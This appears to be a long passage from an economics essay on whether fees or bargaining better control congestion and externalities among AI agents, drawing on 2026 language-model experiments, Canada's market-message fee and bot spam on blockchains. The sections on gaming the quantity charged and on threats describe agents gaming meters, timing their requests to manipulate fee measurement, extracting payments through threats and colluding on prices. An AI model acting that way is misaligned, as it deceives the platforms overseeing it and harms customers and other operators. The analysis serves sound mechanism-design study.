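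Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat the free-riding as a warning, which it is for teams that rely on goodwill, but it is more encouraging for a Pigouvian charge. In one round, o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation and giving nothing maximized its own payoff. An agent that free-rides for that reason should stop when a fee makes free-riding more expensive. O3-mini at its low and medium settings is more worrying, because it tended to contribute a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened.

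### Why a fee is a different test

Neither experiment tested a fee that a platform sets and collects. The penalties depended on players who were willing to pay to punish others, and a selfish player has no reason to punish anyone in the last round. So even if every agent would respond perfectly to a penalty it expected, punishment can fail because nobody punishes or because the punishers choose the wrong targets.

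A central fee avoids both problems. In Teo's game, a player gets 1 for a token it keeps and 0.4 for one it contributes. If the organizer charges 0.7 for every token kept, keeping one is worth only 0.3, so a selfish player contributes everything. The player also doesn't have to guess who might punish it. The fee only transfers tokens, whereas each point of punishment destroys 4 tokens (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target).

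The shared queue would make a cleaner test. A researcher could tell a language model that the other agent always sends 3 requests, state the fee, and ask how many to send. An agent that maximizes its operator's earnings should send 4.5 requests on average with no fee, 3 at a fee of 3, and 1.5 at a fee of 6. A fixed refund should not change these numbers. If the agent cuts back as much at a fee of 0.1 as it does at the larger fees, it is reacting to the word "fee" and not to the amount.

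The instructions would matter too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal, so contributing generously didn't conflict with a model's instructions. A deployed agent is usually instructed to do something for its operator and may behave quite differently.

### Money that the agent cannot keep

An agent that keeps no money responds to a fee according to how heavily it weighs a unit of its operator's money against a unit of progress on its other goals. If that weight is *w*, the agent acts as though a fee of *t* were *wt*. The weight might be near 1 for an agent told to keep costs down and near 0 for one told only to finish a report by five o'clock.

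If every agent gave fees half their proper weight, the platform could charge 6 instead of 3 and still get the best total of 6 requests. This doesn't work when the agents differ. At a fee of 3, two agents that each either weigh the fee fully or ignore it would leave their operators with these amounts:

| A's agent | B's agent | Requests by A and B | A's operator keeps | B's operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
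| Weighs the fee | Weighs the fee | 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Weighs the fee | Ignores the fee | 2 and 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Ignores the fee | Ignores the fee | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, B's operator pays 15 in fees and still comes out ahead, because A's agent makes room for all the extra requests. An operator may therefore want an agent that ignores fees, at least while other operators' agents make room for it. Welfare is 35, higher than the 32 without a fee, but the agent that responds properly loses.

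Prepaid budgets can also make a fee less effective. Suppose an operator gives its agent 12 to spend each round and no reason to save any of it. At a fee of 3, the agent can afford 4 requests, which is as many as it would have sent if requests were free. The fee only caps the number of requests, and here the cap is too high to reduce them. The operator can fix this by telling the agent that unspent money counts as earnings.

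### Gaming the quantity charged

An agent that responds to a charge will look for the cheapest way to reduce its bill, which may not be the way the platform intended. If the fee is 3 per request, an agent can pack two jobs into one request that takes twice as long, and so pay half as much for the same delay. When both agents do this, the effective fee is 1.5 per job, they send 3.5 jobs each instead of 3, and welfare is 35 instead of 36.

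Agents can also manipulate a fee that follows the measured damage. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that agents react to the current fee and don't try to influence the next one. But suppose the platform measures the queue during the first minute of every hour. If two agents each send only one request during that minute, the platform measures 1 of damage per request and moves the fee towards 1 instead of 3. The agents can then send more for the rest of the hour. Measuring at random times prevents this.

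Agents can also collect payments without doing what the payments are for. Two agents with the same operator could exploit the mediator that pays them to adopt a new data format. If both switch, they receive 0.7 each, or 1.4 in total. If only one switches, it receives 1.1 and the other earns 0.5, for a total of 1.6. The operator therefore does better by keeping one agent on the old format for as long as the mediator keeps paying. The no-regret assumption rules this out, because the agent that holds back would earn more by switching, but an operator that cares about the total has no reason to make its agents behave that way.

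An agent that pays others can become easier to cheat as training continues. In the game Cleanup, Yang and colleagues tested a harvester's payments against scripted partners at several points in training. Up to about 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid clearly more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had stopped distinguishing misses from cleaning. A partner that noticed this could have collected payments without removing any waste. Occasional deliberate misses during training would have kept the harvester's payments accurate. A platform could similarly keep sending test requests that try to cheat its meter.

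## Do AI agents reach efficient bargains?

The Coase theorem assumes that agents who could both gain from a deal will find one and keep to it. In 2026, several research groups tested this by putting language models in games where a deal would help. The models mostly did well at agreeing to contracts that a third party enforced. They did worse when one side was stronger, and some did worse when they knew more about each other.

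### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents through four social dilemmas and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. Each agent had instructions to maximize its own points. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. Newer models exist, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024.

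Two of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. In the third, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower number earns more.

The agents played each game with no help and under several arrangements meant to make cooperation worthwhile. The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, so an average payoff of 1.8 scores 0.8.

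| Arrangement | How it works | Score with an equal mix of models | Score after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediator | Agents can let a third party with published rules choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
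| Simple reputation | Agents meet new partners and see each partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Fuller reputation | Agents also see the records of their partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |

The agents wrote the contracts themselves, in four steps:

1. Each agent proposed a contract.
2. All the agents voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and chance settled ties.
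3. Each agent accepted or rejected the winner.
4. They played the game, with the payments in force if everyone had accepted.

In most games, at least one proposed contract won every participant's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the agents accepted winning contracts even more often. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as free-riding for every player, whatever the others did. Contracts for the investment game were harder to write, and every model except Claude produced one that worked only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

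An efficient contract can still be a bad deal for one operator. In the public-goods game, the average payoff with contracts was 1.44, close to the maximum of 1.5. But Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if every agent had free-ridden, because payments transferred its earnings to other agents. Claude's results varied a lot across the three repetitions, so this may not be typical.

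The last column of the table comes from a calculation of what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. It starts with equal shares of all six agents and, in each of 1,000 steps, raises the share of those that earn more than average. This drives out the few cooperators when no arrangement is in place, but with contracts, mediators or repetition it drives out agents that handle the arrangement badly, chiefly GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In one such calculation for the public-goods game, Qwen3-30B started with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst, because its early success had depended on playing against weaker agents.

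This supports Coase's view, since contracts work better when operators choose models selfishly. The result assumes that operators can tell which model earns them more.

Reputation did badly, which matters because agents on a shared server mostly meet strangers. The fuller record lowered the score, even though it should help an agent distinguish a partner that exploits others from one that only punishes exploiters. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

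Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller reputation system can each support full cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. The experiments also made bargaining easier, because every agent knew all the payoffs, no group had more than three players, and nobody could evade a payment.

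### Contracts between unequal partners

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on a harder task. Red and Blue each try to cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite corner. An agent must use a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one, but each agent has chips only in its own color. An agent that finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't finish gets nothing.

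Agents could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. With a contract, they negotiated in advance which squares each would pay for, and a program made the payments. Contracts raised their combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

Whether a contract helped depended on its form. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract and 79 per cent with one that a program enforced. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move, both finished 46 per cent of the time. These contracts covered about as many squares as the program-enforced ones, which was usually not quite enough, but the agents seemed to treat them as having settled everything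 and made half as many further deals.

Contracts increased mutual benefit less when Red could finish alone and Blue couldn't. Suppose Red has a direct route over red squares. Without a contract, Red finishes in six moves with 10 of its 16 chips left and scores 70, while Blue needs two of Red's chips and scores nothing. If each pays for two of the other's squares, both score 70. That doubles total welfare, but Red has no reason to agree because its score stays the same. If Blue pays for three of Red's squares instead, Red scores 75 and Blue 65, so both gain.

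To collect that extra payment, Red has to see that it should change its route to cross blue squares. The models rarely managed this. Without contracts, no model found an outcome on these boards that left both agents better off than they would have been alone. Program-enforced contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change Red's. In 49 per cent of these contracts, each agent paid for the same number of squares.

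The results are efficient in that welfare rose, but they depend on Red helping for free. An agent that bargained harder for its operator might get the 75, or might demand so much that the deal fell through. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, and all six were fairly old: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen 3.

### When agents know too much

In Coase's example, the farmer and cattle-raiser know each other's costs. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents bargain better when they know each other's values, using ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Agents received either no information about the other side's values, a rough fact such as which goods it preferred, or the exact figures.

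In one test, two agents traded two kinds of goods over up to eight messages. When the agents learned exact values instead of a ranking, their combined gains fell from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum with GPT-6 Sol, but rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Exact values helped some models find good trades, but also let an agent work out how much it could demand before the other side would walk away. In markets that gave the second agent more room to make such demands, its gains rose by 11.1 percentage points with GPT-6 Sol, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

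The auctions were worse. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, with no chance to revise it. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller would part with it for 20. If both know this, the seller may ask for 90 and the buyer may offer 30, so they lose a trade worth 80. Something like this happened often:

| Model | Share of possible gains when agents know only how values and costs rank | Share when they know the exact figures |
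|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried also did worse in auctions with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

When two agents haggled over a single item, exact figures often made the split more lopsided without making the bargain less efficient. A sale adds the same amount to welfare at any price, so only a failure to agree wastes anything. With six messages and exact figures, copies of Grok 4.7 agreed every time, up from 80 per cent with rough information. But sellers took 98.7 per cent of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. That is efficient in Coase's sense, but an operator whose agent always moves second would get little of the gain.

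More information can also help. When the agents traded ten kinds of goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, so knowing exact values raised combined gains for nine of the ten models. A mediator that knew everything and proposed deals to maximize total gains also came close to the best result. A platform might therefore do well to collect exact figures and keep them from the bargainers, if the operators would report them truthfully.

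### Private information

They often won't, and no clever procedure can fully solve this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, no trading procedure can do all of the following:

- complete every trade that is worth making;
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part;
- run without outside money;
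- make honesty each side's best choice on average.

*Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2015) extended this to one-way harms, as when a polluter affects a neighbour who can't affect it back. The polluter is like a seller of its own freedom to choose.

Suppose A gains something between 0 and 100 by running a heavy job at noon instead of midnight. Every amount is equally likely, and only A knows the true one. The noon job costs B 80. Abeliuk and colleagues propose that B make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A accepts an offer of *c* if its gain is below *c*, which has a probability of *c*/100, and B then saves 80 − *c*. B's expected gain is therefore

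*c*(80 − *c*)/100,

which is highest at *c* = 40.

If A's gain is between 40 and 80, it rejects the offer and runs the job at noon, even though moving it would raise welfare. The offer adds 24 to welfare on average, compared with 32 if A moved the job whenever that raised welfare. B could offer more and lose fewer deals, but it would then overpay in the deals A would have accepted anyway. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that a series of offers announced in advance does no better than a single offer.

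A Coasean would reply that missing information causes the trouble, not bargaining itself. In these one-directional cases, an efficient outcome is an equilibrium if everyone knows the payoffs. B can also learn what A will accept by dealing with it repeatedly, as in the procedure of Scheid and colleagues, as long as A doesn't hold out for more.

A Pigouvian charge needs less information than bargaining here. If the platform knows that running the job at noon costs B 80, it can charge A 80 for running it then. A will move the job if and only if its gain from running it at noon is below 80. Bargaining has the advantage only when the platform knows much less about the harm than B does and B cannot easily prove it.

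### Payments that backfire

In CoopEval, a contract needed everybody's consent. If any agent can instead promise payments on its own, those promises can destroy an efficient outcome, even though nobody has to accept the money. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that this can happen even when everyone has complete information and promising is free.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a game like the following. Two agents want to write to the same file, and they corrupt it if both write at once.

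| What they do | A gets | B gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waits, B writes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A writes, B waits | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both write | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Total welfare is highest, at 3, when agent A waits while agent B writes to the file, and A then gets 1. But A can make a binding promise to pay B 20 if this happens. Waiting while B writes would then leave A with −19, which is worse than the −10 it gets if both write and corrupt the file. The promise therefore works as a threat that A will write no matter what B does, and B's best reply is to wait. A gets 2 instead of 1, total welfare falls to 2, and A never pays the 20.

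The shared queue has a milder version. Suppose each agent can send only 3 or 4 requests. A would earn 18 from an equal deal in which both send 3, but it can earn more by sending 4 itself and promising B 1.1 for sending 3. B accepts because it gets 16.1, compared with 16 if it also sent 4. A keeps 18.9. Total welfare is 35 instead of the 36 they would get from the equal deal, and unless B makes an offer of its own, A has no reason to propose anything more efficient.

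Sometimes neither player will make the first offer. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. To persuade a player who expects defection to cooperate, the other must offer more than 3. That would leave the player making the offer with less than 2, which is worse than the 3 it gets from mutual defection. The paper's solution is a conditional offer ("I'll promise you 3 if you promise me 3"), which takes effect only if the other player accepts.

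Geffner and colleagues offer a more general repair, in which agents promise money in small steps and each further round of promises takes place only if every agent votes for it. Suppose two agents could switch to a new data format. If both switch, the first gains 10 and the second loses 3. If only one switches, both lose 2. A single promise of 1 from the first agent can be enough to keep the second on the new format, because the second then loses 2 by switching, the same as it would lose by being left behind. The second agent would end up worse off than before anyone bargained.

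Under the step-by-step rule, the first agent promises 1 in each of six rounds. If it stops early, the second agent ends the talks and both keep the old format. After six rounds they switch, and the first gains 4 and the second 3. The threat to return to the old format stays credible because no single step is large enough to remove that format as a safe fallback.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for almost any game with a finite number of choices. It can reach any division of the maximum welfare that leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium, as long as small changes in the payoffs wouldn't upset that equilibrium. They don't prove that agents will find such an outcome. Smaller steps require more rounds, but software can get through thousands quickly.

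The order of promises can also matter when one side knows more than the other. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an informed adviser and a decision-maker, such as a seller's agent that knows whether a product is faulty and a buyer's agent that doesn't. If both promise payments at the same time, welfare can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments. If the buyer promises first, an efficient outcome is always possible, though bad ones may be too.

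Choosing the rules of bargaining carefully is a good Coasean answer to Jackson and Wilkie. But somebody has to impose those rules, and a platform that can do that could probably also charge a fee.

### Groups where everyone waits for the others

Agreements get harder to form as the group grows, because each member would rather let the others hold back. Suppose all the agents in the shared queue except one sign a deal to maximize their combined earnings. The signers then act like a single agent facing the holdout. Each side sends 4 requests and earns 16, but the signers have to split their 16 among themselves.

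| Agents | Each earns with no deal | Each earns if all sign | The holdout earns if the rest go ahead | Each signer then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.3 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 16 | 0.16 |

With two agents, an agent gains nothing by refusing to sign. With five, an agent that refuses earns more than twice what it would by signing. The other four can credibly threaten to cancel the deal, because they earn 4 either way. With eleven agents, the threat is not credible, because cancelling would cut each signer's earnings from 1.6 to 1.

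The Coasean reply is a contract that is void unless everyone signs. In a group of eleven, an agent that refuses to sign then gets 1 instead of 16, so it does better to sign and get 3.3. The contracts in CoopEval and in the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues worked this way. But a unanimity rule lets one stubborn or disconnected agent block a hundred others, which brings back the holdout problem that Krier hopes to limit with bargaining clubs and fees. The other hundred would also be tempted to drop the rule and sign a new contract without that agent.

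*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies the same logic to firms that replace workers with AI, rather than to software agents that bargain. A firm that replaces a worker saves on wages, but the worker then spends less on what the industry sells. In an industry of *N* firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only 1/*N* of that lost spending.

Suppose replacing a worker who earns 100 saves 70 and removes 35 of spending, in line with the paper's illustrative values. Suppose also that the extra cost of fitting AI into each job rises steadily from 0 for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. A single firm would replace 35 per cent of its workers, because beyond that point the saving no longer covers the lost spending plus the cost of fitting AI into the job. With two firms, each would replace 52.5 per cent, and with ten, 66.5 per cent, even though the firms' combined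 profits are highest at 35 per cent. A tax of 31.5 per worker replaced would lead ten firms to replace only 35 per cent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that bargaining can't solve this, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement would enforce itself. That argument doesn't suffice against Coase, because defecting is also the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents cooperated in that game once they had a contract that someone else enforced. The better objection is that thousands of firms would each prefer to stay out of the contract.

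The harm in this model is also partly pecuniary. In the basic version, firms produce as much as before but sell it at a lower price, so buyers gain some of what the firms lose. The model counts profits and wages but not the buyers' gain, so the tax may be too high. The free-rider problem is the same whatever the size of the true harm.

### Threats and people without an agent

An agent that can be paid not to harm others has a reason to threaten harm. Suppose A and B have agreed to send 3 requests each and earn 36 together. C has no use for the server, but it threatens to send 3 worthless requests a round unless they pay. With those requests on the server, A and B could earn at most 20.25 together, so they would pay C up to 15.75 not to send them.

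The payment is only a transfer. The waste comes from the effort C puts into making the threat believable, and from the next twenty agents that copy it.

Language models already use milder forms of leverage. In the board game, the models other than Llama argued in 54 per cent of their contract negotiations that the other player depended on them more than the reverse. When the agents bargained over points instead of squares, a stronger player that said "take it or leave it" came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Wyse and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would create a harm just to sell its removal.

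Coase answered that such manoeuvres don't change the final outcome, which is true if the threat works and everyone then keeps to the bargain. A better response is to assign the rights differently, because C has nothing to sell if A and B own the queue. A fee also helps. In a free queue, C can carry out its threat at no cost, but with a fee of 3 per request it would pay 9 a round for requests that earn it nothing. A and B could then reasonably refuse to pay and expect C to give up.

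People without an agent have no such protection, and a good bargain between agents can leave them worse off. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can turn into collusion, and their Traveler's Dilemma game shows how. In their explanation of the game, two sellers each choose a price and can win customers by undercutting the other, so "cooperation" means that both charge the highest price. Contracts raised the sellers' average payoff from 2.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and to the full 5 once better-scoring models had spread.

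This bargain is efficient for the two sellers, but their customers would call it price-fixing. The higher price transfers money from customers to sellers, and it also causes a real loss because some people stop buying. The Coasean reply is to give the customers agents too, so that they can organize a boycott or pay the sellers to charge less. That could work for regular customers of a large platform, but people who don't know that a deal between two programs has affected them can't bargain over it, so competition law or a charge has to protect them.

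## What happened when automated programs were charged

Operators already pay for what their programs do on Canadian stock exchanges, on low-fee blockchains and, to a small extent so far, on websites. The stock-market and blockchain programs are trading bots that follow strategies people wrote for them, not language-model agents. Their history is good evidence about how operators react to a charge, since a firm can rewrite or switch off a bot that costs too much. It provides little evidence about whether a language-model agent would weigh the charge by itself.

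### Canada's fee on market messages

A trader on a stock exchange can post a limit order, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and wait for someone to accept it. A market order trades immediately against the best offer already posted. Market makers post offers both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Most are now fast programs that change or cancel their offers many times for each trade, and the regulator's surveillance computers must process every change.

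Until April 2012, the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), a non-profit regulator, recovered its costs by charging only for trades. From April 1 it also charged for messages, meaning every trade and every order that a trader submitted, changed or cancelled. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) cites a bank's figures of about $0.00022 per message and $0.055 per trade for that month. The exchange paid a rebate of about 63 cents when a typical limit order traded. A market maker that sent 1,000 messages for each trade would have spent about a third of its rebate on message fees.

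Traders didn't know these prices in advance, because IIROC divided its costs according to each firm's share of the month's activity. To predict its fee, a firm had to forecast everyone else's messages as well as its own. If the regulator's costs stay the same and everyone sends 30 per cent fewer messages, the fee per message rises by 43 per cent, whereas a Pigouvian charge would normally fall as congestion eased.

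From March to April, the total number of trades, quotes and cancellations in Canada's main share index fell by around 30 per cent, and spreads widened by 9 per cent. Malinova and colleagues also mention a later study covering 19 months that found wider spreads on one of Canada's smaller exchanges, so the widening was probably not a one-month fluke.

Spreads probably widened because market makers can lose money on out-of-date offers. Suppose a market maker offers a share at $10.01 and news raises its value to $10.05. If the market maker doesn't change the offer in time, a faster trader buys the share and gains 4 cents at the market maker's expense. When each change costs money, market makers update less often and ask for a wider spread to cover the extra losses.

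The gains and losses were uneven. Institutions, which build up large positions, paid wider spreads on their market orders, yet their returns from those orders over the day almost doubled. Small investors paid no more on market orders but earned less from their limit orders, and less overall. (A 2018 version of the study did find wider spreads for small investors, by 0.9 basis points, or hundredths of a per cent.)

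*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) helps explain why some institutions gained. It examined about 1.2 million large trades in Canada between January 2012 and June 2013. A fund that buys millions of dollars' worth of shares usually splits the order into pieces, and fast programs can detect the early pieces and change their offers before the rest arrive. After the fee, fast traders sent about 20 per cent fewer messages a day. The price impact of large trades, which is the part of their cost that grows with size, fell by about 15 per cent overall and by 28 per cent for institutions whose past trades had been most profitable.

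But the fixed part of the cost rose by about three basis points, probably because of wider spreads. The two effects cancelled out for trades of about $2 million, where three basis points come to $600. Institutional trades smaller than that became more expensive, and larger ones became cheaper.

The fee counted the burden of each message and ignored its benefits. Suppose an update costs 1 to process but saves other traders 3 through better prices. The right charge is then −2, a payment to the market maker. Another update might withdraw an offer just before a pension fund reaches it, costing others 2 on top of the processing, so the right charge is 3. IIROC charged the same for both. It aimed to recover costs, so this is hardly a failure by its own standard, but the micro-taxes that Tomašev and colleagues suggest have the same weakness.

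It's also hard to say whether the fee raised or lowered welfare. Much of what one trader loses through a wider spread goes to another, so the 9 per cent doesn't measure waste. The effects on total welfare include the processing saved and the worthwhile trades that never happened, and neither study adds them up.

### Why trading bots flood cheap blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers check and store. Users pay for gas, a measure of the computation a transaction needs. Base, a fast and cheap blockchain built on Ethereum, hosts many automated exchanges. The same token can briefly cost 1.00 on one exchange and 1.01 on another, and a bot that buys on the first and sells on the second keeps the difference.

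On Base, a bot can't see other people's transactions until they are in a published block, and by then a rival has usually taken the opportunity. Many bots therefore send transactions blindly. Each transaction checks prices when it runs, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. Failed attempts cost so little that one success can pay for hundreds of them.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes one such bot. (Flashbots develops markets for these trading opportunities.) A successful trade earned the bot 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees, but the bot sent about 350 failed transactions for each success. A successful trade and its failed transactions together used about 132 million gas, while the trade alone would have needed as little as 200,000.

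Estimates of how much gas the bots use differ. In a sample from February 2025, Flashbots found that transactions that checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens used 56 per cent of Base's gas and paid 14 per cent of its fees. On OP Mainnet, a similar chain, the figures were about 57 and 9 per cent. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of over half the gas and under a quarter of the fees on both chains in early 2025. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) estimates that failed arbitrage attempts used about 21 per cent of Base's gas from June 2025 to February 2026. That figure is lower partly because it covers a later period and leaves out bots that look for other opportunities, such as unpaid loans they can liquidate.

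When Base added capacity, bots took much of it, which left less for ordinary users. Flashbots found that bots took almost all the capacity added between November 2024 and February 2025. Wang and colleagues, who look at a longer period, put the bots' share at about half. Several services that index blockchain data, including Etherscan, also announced that they would end free access to their Base data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

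### A model of the race

Wang and colleagues explain the number of attempts with a simple model. Suppose bots make *S* attempts in a block, and an opportunity worth *r* appears at a random point among them. The next attempt after it wins. The opportunity has *S* + 1 possible positions, and an attempt follows it in all but the last, so each attempt earns *r*/(*S* + 1) on average. If an attempt costs *c*, bots keep adding attempts until they no longer make a profit, which gives

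*S* = *r*/*c* − 1.

If the opportunity is worth $1, bots make 99 attempts when each costs 1 cent and 49 when each costs 2 cents. They spend almost the whole dollar on fees either way, so the higher fee halves the wasted computation without reducing the bots' profits.

In the full model, ordinary users also respond to the price, and their trades create the opportunities that bots chase. These are the results with the paper's illustrative numbers, when the chain has room for everyone willing to pay the minimum price:

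| Minimum price of gas | Gas used by ordinary users | Gas used by bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,140 | 550 | 33% |
| 20 | 1,080 | 250 | 19% |
| 40 | 960 | 100 | 9% |
| 80 | 720 | 25 | 3% |

Raising the fee from 10 to 20 removes 300 units of bot use and only 60 of ordinary use. Raising it from 40 to 80 removes 75 units of bot use and 240 of ordinary use, so at some point increasing the fee reduces ordinary use more than bot use.

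In the model, once bots have entered, they take a growing share of each extra unit of capacity while space is still scarce. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chain should stop adding capacity when ordinary users would get less than a chosen fraction of the next unit, such as 60 per cent.

The assumption that bots make no profit is doubtful. According to Flashbots, two operators produced more than 80 per cent of the spam on Base, and in a discussion of their paper Wu and Öz suggest that bots keep a large surplus. If two equal operators considered how each new attempt would affect their own other attempts, they would make about 50 attempts for the $1 opportunity instead of 99. Doubling the cost of an attempt would still halve the number, to about 25, so the argument for a fee still holds even though the predicted amount of spam is too high.

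### A capacity cut and a minimum price

Base tried both remedies. On June 18, 2025, it cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million gas. Wang and colleagues compared the 30 days before and after the cut and found that bots' gas use fell by 34 per cent and everyone else's by 24 per cent. The bots' share of gas fell only from 37 to 34 per cent.

Even that improvement may partly have another cause. On July 7, within the 30 days, Base introduced "Flashblocks", which divide each two-second block into slices of a fifth of a second. The early slices have little room for large transactions, but the change added no charge for frequent ones. Wu and Öz find that many of the heaviest bots left, but the total number of failed attempts hardly changed because the average remaining bot of this type made more than four times as many.

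Base then introduced a minimum price for gas in December 2025 and raised it four times by late February. Average bot use fell by 28 per cent between October and February, from 495 billion to 355 billion gas a day. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each step with an equally long period before it (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency):

| New minimum price (gwei) | Date | Change in bots' use | Change in other use | Bots' share |
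|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | December 5 | −40% | +9% | 27% to 17% |
| 0.0005 | December 18 | −55% | +19% | 23% to 10% |
| 0.001 | January 23 | +104% | −6% | 6% to 12% |
| 0.002 | February 3 | +48% | −6% | 10% to 15% |
| 0.005 | February 20 | −20% | −3% | 12% to 10% |

The two rebounds suggest that higher prices don't always mean fewer bots. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices created more opportunities at that time, and caution that other factors may also have contributed to the overall decline. Wu and Öz add that activity across the market shrank in late December, so the 55 per cent fall can't be attributed to pricing alone. But from March to June 2026 the bots' share stayed mostly below 10 per cent, which is hard to explain as a brief lull.

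The capacity cut produced a larger headline fall than the minimum price, 34 per cent against 28, but that doesn't make it the better measure, because it also removed almost a quarter of ordinary use. The minimum price did little visible harm to ordinary users. A reader of Wu and Öz's summary worked out that, with ether at $1,700, a simple payment costs 0.038 cents at the current minimum. At that ether price, the bot that Flashbots followed would have to pay at least $1.12 in fees for every 12 cents it earned. The price per unit of gas is the same for both, but the bot uses nearly 3,000 times as much gas for each success as a simple payment does.

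The bots that remained were also more productive. Wu and Öz distinguish "probing" bots, which search for opportunities while their transactions run, from "targeted" bots, which find an opportunity before sending a transaction to take it. Over the whole study period, probing bots made 23 per cent of successful trades but 95 per cent of failed attempts. While Base was raising its minimum price, they fell from 22 to 8 per cent of active bots. Those that stayed active after the first increase traded 87 cents' worth per attempt, up from 36 cents. Heavy probing continued where the opportunities were valuable enough to cover the fees, which is the result a fee should produce.

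However, the bots responded much less than the simple formula predicts. The minimum rose 25-fold between the first and last steps, so attempts should have fallen by roughly that factor if nothing else changed. Besides the extra opportunities, one likely reason is that the minimum is only part of what bots pay. They also bid for early places in the block and pay for data storage.

Arbitrum, a rival chain, doubled its minimum price in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, bots' use fell by 23 per cent and other use by 16 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced much of an early rebound in bot use to three short-lived bot programs, which produced 45 per cent of all spam on Arbitrum in February. With so few operators involved, one firm's decision can change the result of a before-and-after comparison.

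A minimum gas price is close to a Pigouvian charge because the fee rises with the computation that every machine on the network must repeat. But Base chose the level to reduce spam rather than to match an estimate of the damage. The reader who calculated the cost of a payment thought Base should raise the minimum another tenfold, which would still keep that cost under half a cent.

### Selling the opportunity instead

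Wu and Öz agreed in reply that a tenfold increase would eliminate most of the spam. They expected the roughly 5 per cent that comes from targeted bots to remain, and perhaps to grow. These bots don't use the chain to search. They fail when a rival takes the trade first, and several may race for the same trade however much gas costs.

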